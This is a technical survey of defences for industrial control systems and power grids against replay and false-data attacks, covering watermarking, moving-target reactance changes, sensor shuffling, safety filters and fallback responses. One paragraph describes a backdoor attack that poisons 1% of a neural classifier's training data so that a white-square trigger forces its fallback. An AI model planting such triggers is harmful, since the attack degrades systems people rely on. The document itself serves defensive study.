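Without a watermark, a replay can succeed because the filter and the controller repeat what they did during the recording. Let *F* be the controller's gain, so that *u* = *F*·*x̂*. At each step of the replay, the gap between the filter's present prediction and its prediction during the recording is multiplied by (*A* + *BF*)(*I* − *LC*). If this matrix is stable, the gap shrinks to zero and the chi-squared test raises alarms only at its normal rate. If it is unstable, the gap grows until the test detects the replay.

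With a watermark, the recording contains the effect of an old signal, *φ*′, while the filter's prediction includes the effect of the new one, *φ*. Each step therefore adds *B*(*φ* − *φ*′) to the gap, and the residuals stay larger than normal throughout the replay.

### Signal size against detection delay

The watermark disturbs the plant, so it makes control worse. The usual measure of how badly a controller performs, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands, rises in proportion to the watermark's variance.

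Suppose a vessel's temperature moves 10% of the way back to its resting point each second, and random disturbances of 0.1 °C push it around. Its typical deviation is 0.23 °C. The operator varies the heater to add a watermark, and the sensor is accurate enough to ignore its noise. The part of each reading that the previous one doesn't explain is

*s*ₖ = *y*ₖ₊₁ − 0.9·*y*ₖ.

In normal operation, *s*ₖ equals *φ*ₖ + *w*ₖ. During a replay it equals *φ*′ₖ + *w*′ₖ, which is unrelated to the current watermark. One test checks whether *s* follows the watermark. A cruder test subtracts the watermark and checks only whether the remainder is too large. The table gives approximate average detection delays when each test accumulates evidence as CUSUM does and raises one false alarm a day.

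| Watermark, per second | Typical temperature deviation | Delay if the test follows the watermark | Delay if it checks only size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 °C | No detection | No detection |
| 0.01 °C | 0.23 °C | 17 minutes | 4 hours |
| 0.03 °C | 0.24 °C | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 0.1 °C | 0.32 °C | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |

The middle setting looks like a good compromise for a slow vessel, since it makes the temperature only about 4% more variable. Detecting the replay within seconds increases the variability far more. Sensor noise would lengthen all these detection delays.

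*A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) compares the same two kinds of test in simulations where the watermark raised the control cost by 15%, 45% or 95%. When a sensor developed a fault, the chi-squared test raised an alarm but the test for the watermark did not, because the readings still responded to the watermark. Running both tests could therefore help staff tell a fault from a replay.

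Designers can reduce the loss of control performance caused by a watermark by designing the watermark and the controller together. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simplified chemical system with three tanks.

### Attackers who hear the signal, and attackers who needn't

A watermark shows whether the readings are live, not whether they are true. An attacker who adds a slow bias to live readings leaves the response to the watermark intact without needing to know the secret signal. So does a covert attacker, who alters the commands and subtracts only the effect of that alteration from the readings.

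An attacker who can intercept the watermarked commands and has a model of the plant can also defeat the test for replays. They can calculate the plant's response to the watermark and add it to the false readings. The operator therefore has to encrypt the link to the actuators or generate the watermark somewhere the attacker can't access. The watermark may also help an eavesdropper learn the model, because varied commands make a plant easier to identify.

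### Changing the reactance of power lines

Moving-target defence changes the plant. In a grid, the operator can use devices called D-FACTS to adjust the reactance of some lines, which affects how much power each line carries. The control centre puts the new values into its state estimator, while the attacker still has the old ones.

In the three-bus grid from earlier, all the lines had the same reactance, so true flows satisfied *P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0. If the operator raises the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2 by 20%, the equation becomes

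1.2·*P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0.

The table shows what happens to attacks that were invisible under the old equation. The meters have noise of 0.01 and the false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Change in reactance | Attack | Mismatch | Snapshots that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | *P*₁₂ and *P*₁₃ raised by 0.06 | 0.012 | 3% |
| 50% | *P*₁₂ and *P*₁₃ raised by 0.06 | 0.03 | 13% |
| 20% | *P*₁₂ and *P*₁₃ raised by 0.3 | 0.06 | 75% |
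| 20% | *P*₁₃ and *P*₂₃ raised by any amount | 0 | 1% |

The defence works well against large attacks on the altered line, but noise can still mask small attacks. The last attack goes undetected because it doesn't involve that line. Changing all three reactances by the same percentage would expose no attacks, since the loop equation would still hold.

Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, found the same weakness on a four-bus grid. They tested four changes, each raising one line's reactance by 20%, against two attacks. With every change, one of the attacks went completely undetected, even without measurement noise. They concluded that random changes are unreliable and that the operator should make the new set of possible readings as different as possible from the old one.

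The smallest angle *θ* between the two sets measures that difference. In *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids*, Xu, Jaimoukh and Teng (2021) proved for a linearised grid model that *θ* determines the worst case. If an attack's total size is *a* times the noise, the change in reactance raises the average of the chi-squared statistic by at least *a*²·sin²*θ*. With *a* = 10 and *θ* = 10°, the guaranteed rise is only about 3.

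Xu and colleagues cite typical limits of 20% to 50% on how far a device can change a line's reactance. The grid's layout also matters, because exposing every outdated attack requires at least twice as many lines as non-reference buses. The three-bus grid has three lines and would need four. Changing reactance cannot protect a bus that isn't part of a loop.

### What the changes cost, and how long they last

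Changing the reactances moves power away from the cheapest generation pattern. On the four-bus grid, the cheapest of the four changes raised the generation cost by 0.1%, while another raised it by 1.1%. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the added cost to an insurance premium, because the operator pays it whether or not anyone attacks.

An attacker can also learn the new reactances from new readings. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite an estimate that this takes 500 to 1,000 snapshots for a 14-bus grid, and they suggest changing the reactances every hour. At one snapshot every 5 to 10 seconds, an attacker would need between 42 minutes and 2.8 hours to collect enough, so a fast attacker could finish before the next change.

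In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that detection fell as the attacker collected more readings after the changes. It fell fastest when the operator used one optimised plan for each situation, because similar situations produced similar plans. Choosing at random from several good plans slowed the decline.

The same study also compared ways of choosing the changes, including a reinforcement-learning method from earlier work and its own diffusion model. The tests used a simulated 118-bus grid with devices on about 20% of the lines and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

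| Method | Attacks detected | Added generation cost per hour | Changes that gave a solvable power flow | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimisation | 95.7% | $5,300 | 97.7% | 19.5 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.3% | $7,600 | 78.7% | 0.12 s |
| Diffusion model | 98.5% | $1,700 | 94.3% | 0.59 s |

Reinforcement learning was fast but did worse on every other measure. Over a fifth of its changes led to a grid state that the power-flow software couldn't solve, so an operator would have to check each change before applying it. Even the cheapest method would cost about $15 million over a year of continuous use.

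These high detection rates depend on large changes and large attacks. The devices could alter a line's reactance by up to 50%, and the attacks shifted each part of the state by 10% to 100% of its range. *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits* (Wu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a harder case on a 118-bus grid, with changes of at most about 13% and a limit on how often devices could switch. With three devices active at a time, the defence detected the hardest attack in only about 13% of trials, at a false-alarm rate near 5%. In another period, activating all 16 available devices gave a predicted minimum detection rate of only 11%.

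### Reinforcement learning that shuffles sensor labels

A second use of reinforcement learning changes which label each sensor's data carries, without changing the lines. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the labels at the device that collects the readings and restores them at the control centre. An attacker who tries to falsify one sensor's reading in transit will often alter another's instead, which makes the attack easier to detect.

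Every few seconds, the learned defender chooses which sensors' labels to shuffle and how to restore them. The control centre restores some labels with a shared secret and others by matching the readings to predicted values. On a simulated 118-bus grid, only 1.7% of false values both reached their intended sensor and escaped detection.

The attacks were easier to detect than the invisible ones described earlier. On a 14-bus grid, the ordinary check caught 69% of the falsified sensors without shuffling. Haider and colleagues also trained an attacker that received the defender's latest settings, but not the label assignments. The share of successful hidden injections stayed below 3%, but on the 118-bus grid the error in the restored readings rose from 5% to 21%.

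Shuffling can be worse than no defence if an attacker steals the secret. When 20% of the 14-bus grid's sensors were shuffled and the attacker used the stolen secret to restore every label, 46% of injections succeeded unnoticed, compared with 31% without any defence. Shuffling also can't protect a reading that someone falsifies before it reaches the collecting device, because the false value is then sent with its own label.

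### False readings with too little noise

Some of the grid attacks described earlier used a neural network to generate false readings. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found that such readings can fit the physical equations more closely than real readings do. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average reading for a given input. Meter noise is unpredictable, so the output contains little of it and the residuals are unusually small.

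The ordinary chi-squared test raises an alarm only when its statistic is too high, so it misses values that are unusually low. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold and set both thresholds from normal data, so that each would flag about 2.5% of true snapshots. They tested three kinds of generator.

| Grid | Median statistic, true readings | Median statistic, false readings | Detected by the ordinary test | Detected with two thresholds |
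|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 40 | 2 to 10 | 1% to 5% | 89% to 93% |
| 118 buses | 355 | 8 to 16 | 2% to 5% | 99% |

The false-alarm rate was about 4%. The detection rate for one attack on the 14-bus grid fell to 70–88% when the meter noise was correlated or not normally distributed. Adding the lower threshold requires almost nothing extra and doesn't disturb the grid.

An attacker could probably correct the flaw by adding noise. On the 14-bus grid, true readings give an average statistic of about 41. If a false snapshot has a statistic of 10, adding independent noise with three-quarters of the normal variance to every reading would raise the expected statistic to about 41. The attacker could estimate the normal noise from old recordings. This wouldn't work equally well for every snapshot, because the statistics varied widely, and correlated noise would be harder to imitate. Liu and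 colleagues left such attackers to future work.

The lower threshold also cannot detect a replay or an attack that adds a calculated offset to live readings, because both keep the real meter noise.

### When the controller is learned

The test of a watermark on a learned controller used a simulated robot arm rather than a plant. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) added the watermark to the commands of a neural policy that guides the arm using camera images. A second network predicted how the images should change in response, and a third adjusted the size of the watermark.

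The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the watermark and none without it. The median delay with the watermark was 1.23 seconds. But the detector also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, a rate too high for a control room.

The team froze the robot's policy before training the network that chose the watermark. They didn't report how much the watermark alone affected the robot's performance, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a learned policy tolerates a watermark.

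The watermark moves the plant and so changes the sensor readings, and a policy with steep local gain may overreact to those changes. An operator would therefore have to test the policy in simulation. Training with the watermark switched on should help, since it penalises such overreactions, but the operator would have to test the policy again before using a larger watermark.

Some policies can't carry a small added signal. If the policy only switches a pump on or off, the operator would have to vary the switching times instead, which adds wear.

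Moving-target defence raises a similar problem, because a policy trained on one set of reactances may control the grid poorly after they change. Its training should therefore cover the full range of reactances that the devices allow. None of the studies of reactance changes tested a learned grid controller.

Some plants may not be able to accept any deliberate disturbance. Azzam and colleagues warn that a watermark may degrade control performance too much in safety-critical systems. A valve that is already fully open also can't be opened further to carry a signal. Operators of such plants can still use the lower alarm threshold, which needs no change to the process.

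## What should the controller do when a check fails?

An alarm does not by itself change the controller's next command. In *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019) simulated two connected tanks under a model predictive controller, and a false level reading made both overflow. Their detection algorithm ends when it raises an alarm and doesn't specify what the pump should do next.

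The table lists the possible responses from mildest to most severe. The times are for a tank with a base of 1.5 m² and flows of 2.5 m³ an hour. Its high mark is at 0.8 m and its rim at 1.1 m, as in the treatment testbed.

| Response | Information it needs | How long the tank stays safe | Harm if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert an operator | Only the alarm | Possibly only minutes | The operator's time |
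| Drop the suspect channel | Which channel is false, and others that can replace it | As long as the other channels are true | Less precise control and less redundancy |
| Run on model predictions | A process model and a correct starting level | About 9 hours with a 2% flow error | An error in the level that grows until someone restores the reading |
| Restrict commands with a safety filter | A set of levels that includes the true one | As long as some command is safe for every level in the set | Slower filling or lower output |
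| Hand over to a fallback controller | Readings that the attacker can't alter | As long as those readings are true | Worse performance |
| Shut down | A safe resting state and a reliable way to reach it | Indefinitely, if the valves hold | Lost production and a restart |

### Alerting an operator or dropping a channel

After an alert, the controller keeps acting on the suspect readings. Suppose an attacker freezes the level reading at 0.7 m while the inlet is open and the pump is off. The water rises 2.8 cm a minute and reaches the rim in about 14 minutes. If an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alert and act on it, the check has about four minutes to raise it. An alert is enough on its own only in much slower plants.

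Dropping the suspect channel is quicker. If one of three level sensors fails a check, the controller can use the other two. The danger is dropping the wrong channel. In the earlier example with three flow meters, two false readings made the accurate meter look faulty, and dropping it would leave the controller with only the false readings.

A learned policy also takes a fixed set of inputs, so the controller has to replace a missing reading. Substituting zero could produce an input unlike any in the policy's training, so an estimate from the other sensors is safer. Training could include episodes with missing channels.

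*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) identifies which of a vehicle's sensors are compromised and corrects only those. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* instead calculates the probability that each sensor's data is false. The conventionally controlled pole on a cart described earlier had a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. Each contributed to different parts of the state estimate, so the pattern of alarms indicated which one to suspect.

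If a failed check has more than one plausible explanation, the controller can send a command that would produce different readings under each one. Once it drops a sensor, it recalculates its recent estimates without that sensor's data, which removes errors the attack has already caused.

In 50 simulations of each attack, the pole fell much less often with this method than with the alternatives. The test commands also helped the method stop flagging a sensor after an attack on it had ended. Without them, the wheel encoder stayed flagged because an attack on the motion sensor was still causing alarms. In a plant, such commands would disturb the process, as a watermark does.

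### How long can a controller run on predictions?

If no other sensor can replace the suspect reading, the controller can use a predicted value. The survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) describes systems that switch to predicted states after an alarm. For the tank, the controller can predict the level from the mass balance, starting from the last trusted level.

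Suppose the true inflow is 2% higher than the model's figure of 2.5 m³ an hour:

1. The model misses 0.05 m³ of water an hour.
2. Spread over 1.5 m², that is an error of 3.3 cm an hour.
3. The controller closes the inlet when the *predicted* level reaches 0.8 m, so the tank overflows once the error exceeds 30 cm.
4. At 3.3 cm an hour, this takes about 9 hours.

| Error in the inflow | Drift per hour | Time until the error reaches 30 cm |
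|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8 cm | 36 hours |
| 2% | 3.3 cm | 9 hours |
| 10% | 17 cm | 1.8 hours |
| Inlet stuck open while the model assumes it is shut | 167 cm | 11 minutes |

These times assume that the water flows continuously and that the outflow figure and starting level are correct. If a slow attack had shifted the estimate by 15 cm before the alarm, the 9 hours would fall to 4.5. Starting from an older estimate helps only if the operator knows roughly when the attack began.

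A false alarm causes the same drift, so the controller could flood the tank even without an attacker if nobody restores the level reading. The operator should therefore set a time limit well below 9 hours, after which the controller shuts the inlet or hands over to a fallback.

The time limit is far shorter on a power grid, where the frequency changes whenever generation and demand differ. Suppose the generators have an inertia constant of 5 seconds, which means that their rotating parts store enough energy to supply full output for that long. If the model misjudges the balance by 2% of generating capacity, the frequency of a 60 Hz grid changes by

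0.02 × 60 / (2 × 5) = 0.12 Hz per second.

In about four seconds, the grid's frequency moves 0.5 Hz, enough to risk permanent damage to generators. This estimate ignores the natural response of demand and any generators that still receive true readings, both of which would slow the change. Even so, a 2% error that takes hours to cause harm in the tank could do so within seconds on the grid.

The pole on a cart is another fast system. Running on predictions worked at best for attacks lasting half a second and failed in every simulation of the longer attacks, even though the controller received a signal when the attack ended, which no real controller would have.

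### Restricting the command

A safety filter passes the controller's command to the plant if it is safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible. One common type uses a control barrier function, *h*, which measures the distance to a safety limit. The filter requires

*h*ₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − *γ*)·*h*ₖ,

so each step may use up at most a fraction *γ* of the remaining distance.

This rule needs the true state, which an attack may hide. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) still described provable safety under sensor attack as an open problem. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) analysed when a linear system can stay safe even if the readings fit several states, and *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) made the calculation faster.

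The controller should choose a command that is safe for every plausible state. For example, the tank's readings might fit a level of either 0.80 m or 0.95 m while the pump is off and the filter acts once a minute with *γ* = 0.1.

- At 0.80 m, 30 cm remain, so the level may rise 3 cm in the next minute. Full inflow raises it by only 2.8 cm.
- At 0.95 m, 15 cm remain, so the level may rise only 1.5 cm. That allows an inflow of 1.35 m³ an hour.

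The filter caps the inflow at 1.35 m³ an hour, which is safe in both cases. If the alarm was false and the level is really 0.80 m, the tank fills at about half speed.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, extended this approach to noisy readings by treating each plausible state as a small region. They tested it in simulation and on a real drone with a conventional autopilot, where it kept the drone inside a permitted area during sensor attacks.

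The proof assumes that a suitable command always exists. In a tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, the readings might fit both a nearly full and a nearly empty tank while customers draw water. The inlet should be closed if the tank is nearly full and opened if it is nearly empty, so no command suits both. When the drone's filter found no suitable command, it ordered the drone to stop moving. A plant needs an equivalent fallback but may not have one.

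### GUARDIAN

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, deal with a learned state estimator whose inputs an attacker can perturb slightly. Their filter works in four steps:

1. Before operation, a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the states from which some sequence of commands can keep the system safe, even under the worst disturbances.
2. At each time step, a verification tool bounds the estimator's output over every input that the attacker's perturbation could have hidden. Adding the estimator's known maximum error gives a box that contains the true state.
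3. If the controller's command keeps the system safe from every state in the box, the filter lets it through.
4. Otherwise, the filter chooses the command with the best worst-case result.

In the main experiment, a neural network estimated a taxiing aircraft's position from simulated camera images, and a simple proportional controller steered the aircraft. An attack on the images drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the images. Each calculation took 0.032 seconds, within the 0.1-second control step.

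At one point the box of possible states extended beyond the runway's edge, so no command could guarantee safety from every state in it. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which moved every possible state in a safe direction. The true state was still on the runway. The proof holds only if, near the boundary, some command moves every possible state in a safe direction.

GUARDIAN also adjusts to how much a perturbation can distort the estimate in each state. In a test with one variable, it let the system approach the upper limit, where perturbations had little effect, but intervened earlier near the lower limit, where they had a large effect. A filter that assumed the same maximum error everywhere intervened equally early at both limits.

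The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chose its command, so the filter could also protect a learned policy, but Rober and colleagues tested it only with conventional controllers. The theory covers one control input at a time. The offline calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 grid points per variable, three variables need 125,000 points and ten need about 10¹⁷, so the calculation is impractical for a whole chemical plant.

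The operator must also know the maximum size of the perturbation. An attacker who replaces a level reading completely can exceed any small limit, and a limit wide enough to allow for this would make the box useless. Tan and colleagues instead assume that the attacker can change readings by any amount, but only on a limited number of channels. This assumption better suits a plant with a compromised network link, provided the plant has enough independent sensors.

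### Handing over to another controller

An early design for learned controllers combined a detector with a learned fallback policy. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for states close to normal operation from which the main policy would fail. They trained the detector to recognise those states and the fallback policy to recover from them. At each step, the detector's output determines which policy is used.

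In tests on 20 learned policies for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft, the design prevented 82.6% to 100% of the failures found in the original policies and changed performance by only 5.78% on average. It was less effective against new attacks on the policy and defence together. For a humanoid robot, the defence succeeded against 92% of attacks on the original policy, but a new search of the combined system found only 23% fewer unsafe states than before.

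These attacks changed the true state, as a gust of wind might, and left the readings correct. The results therefore don't show how the design would handle false readings, which would mislead the detector and the fallback policy as well as the main policy. Xiong and colleagues also give no guarantee, because some states may be beyond recovery and the detector learned only from attacks the search had found.

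A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve would be a better basis for the tank's fallback than the PLC's original fixed rules. Those rules also need readings, so switching to them achieves nothing if the PLC uses the same false level reading as the learned controller. A network attacker can't alter the float switch's signal, although the switch can't optimise pumping costs.

### Shutting down, and how far to go

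Shutting the tank's inlet and stopping its pump leaves the water level where it is. Other plants are harder to stop safely. A hot reactor may still need cooling, and a waterworks that stops pumping can lose pressure in its pipes. False alarms are also more likely when a plant restarts after a shutdown.

A stronger response isn't always more effective. *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) simulated an attack on the power system of a vehicle that had to run for 45 minutes. After an alarm, rule-based logic switched off part of the electrical load.

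| Share of load switched off | Running time | Cost of lost load |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.9 minutes | Not given |
| 20% | 44.5 minutes | 0.022 |
| 40% | 45 minutes | 0.023 |
| 100% | 45 minutes | 0.056 |

Switching off 40% was enough to complete the mission, and switching off everything more than doubled the cost without further gain. The right amount depends on the attack, so an operator would need to test several amounts before settling on one.

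### Attackers who trigger the response on purpose

An attacker may want the check to fail, because if every alarm shuts the plant down, one false reading is enough to stop production. Evading the check can require knowing the process model and the threshold, whereas triggering it may take only one absurd value on one channel, such as a level of 9 m in a tank 1.1 m high.

*Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "nuisance" attacker who keeps setting off alarms so that staff ignore or disable them before the real attack. *RADAMS* (2021), a proposed strategy for managing operators' attention, gives an industrial example. The attacker repeatedly enters wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing a nuclear reactor's temperature. Operators busy with the login alerts may miss the temperature alerts.

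Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied how an attacker can force image classifiers to use their fallback. The classifier's answer is accepted only if a certifier proves that small changes to the image couldn't alter it. Otherwise, the system uses the fallback. By adding 1% poisoned images to the training data, an attacker could make this proof fail whenever a small white square appeared in the image. The share of answers with a proof fell by up to 95 percentage points, and the defences they tried had little or no effect.

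Their formula for the loss also applies to a plant. If the attacker forces the fallback for a share *a* of the time, average performance is

(1 − *a*) × learned controller's performance + *a* × fallback's performance.

Suppose the learned controller uses 10% less pumping energy than the fallback controller. An attacker who forces the plant onto the fallback 60% of the time reduces the saving to 4%, which is tolerable. If the plant instead shuts down when a check fails, the same attacker stops it 60% of the time.

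Raising the alarm threshold doesn't help, because the attacker can simply send a larger false value. Three other measures do help:

- **Respond only to the affected channel.** A level of 9 m is a reason to distrust that sensor, not to stop the plant. An attacker must then discredit more channels than the plant can spare before the controller falls back.
- **Ask for separate evidence before a severe response.** In the slow tank, the controller can run on predictions while someone reads a gauge on site. A fast process may not allow time for this.
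- **Stay in the fallback for a minimum time.** This stops an attacker from wearing out pumps by forcing rapid switches, but it also makes each forced fallback last longer. It therefore works best with a fallback that performs well.

### Why a false response must be safe as well as rare

The alarm threshold limits only accidental false alarms. An attacker who can make the check fail controls how often the response runs and can choose the worst moment, such as when a tank is nearly full. A response that is dangerous one time in a hundred is therefore unacceptable, even if accidental alarms come only once a year.

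In simulations of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant under conventional PI control, predictions from a linear model replaced the suspect sensor reading after an alarm. When an attack halved the pressure reading, this response kept the true pressure from exceeding the safety limit of 3,000 kPa, as it did when there was no response. Responding to false alarms raised the maximum pressure only slightly. With alarm thresholds at a tenth of their usual size, false alarms were common, and the highest pressure after one was 2,794 kPa, compared with a maximum of 2,757 kPa without any alarms.

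Frequent responses can also cost more than they save, even if each one is safe. In the earlier example with about 600 false alarms for each real attack, a response that costs $1,000 each time would have to prevent at least $600,000 of damage per attack. Briefly dropping a channel might save more than it costs, but an automatic shutdown often wouldn't.

The result from the chemical plant may not hold for a learned controller. Predicted readings contain less noise than real ones and may drift into combinations that did not occur in the policy's training. An operator would have to trigger each response repeatedly in a simulator, with no attack under way, and check that the plant stays within its limits. These tests would need to cover start-up and include runs with deliberate errors in the model.
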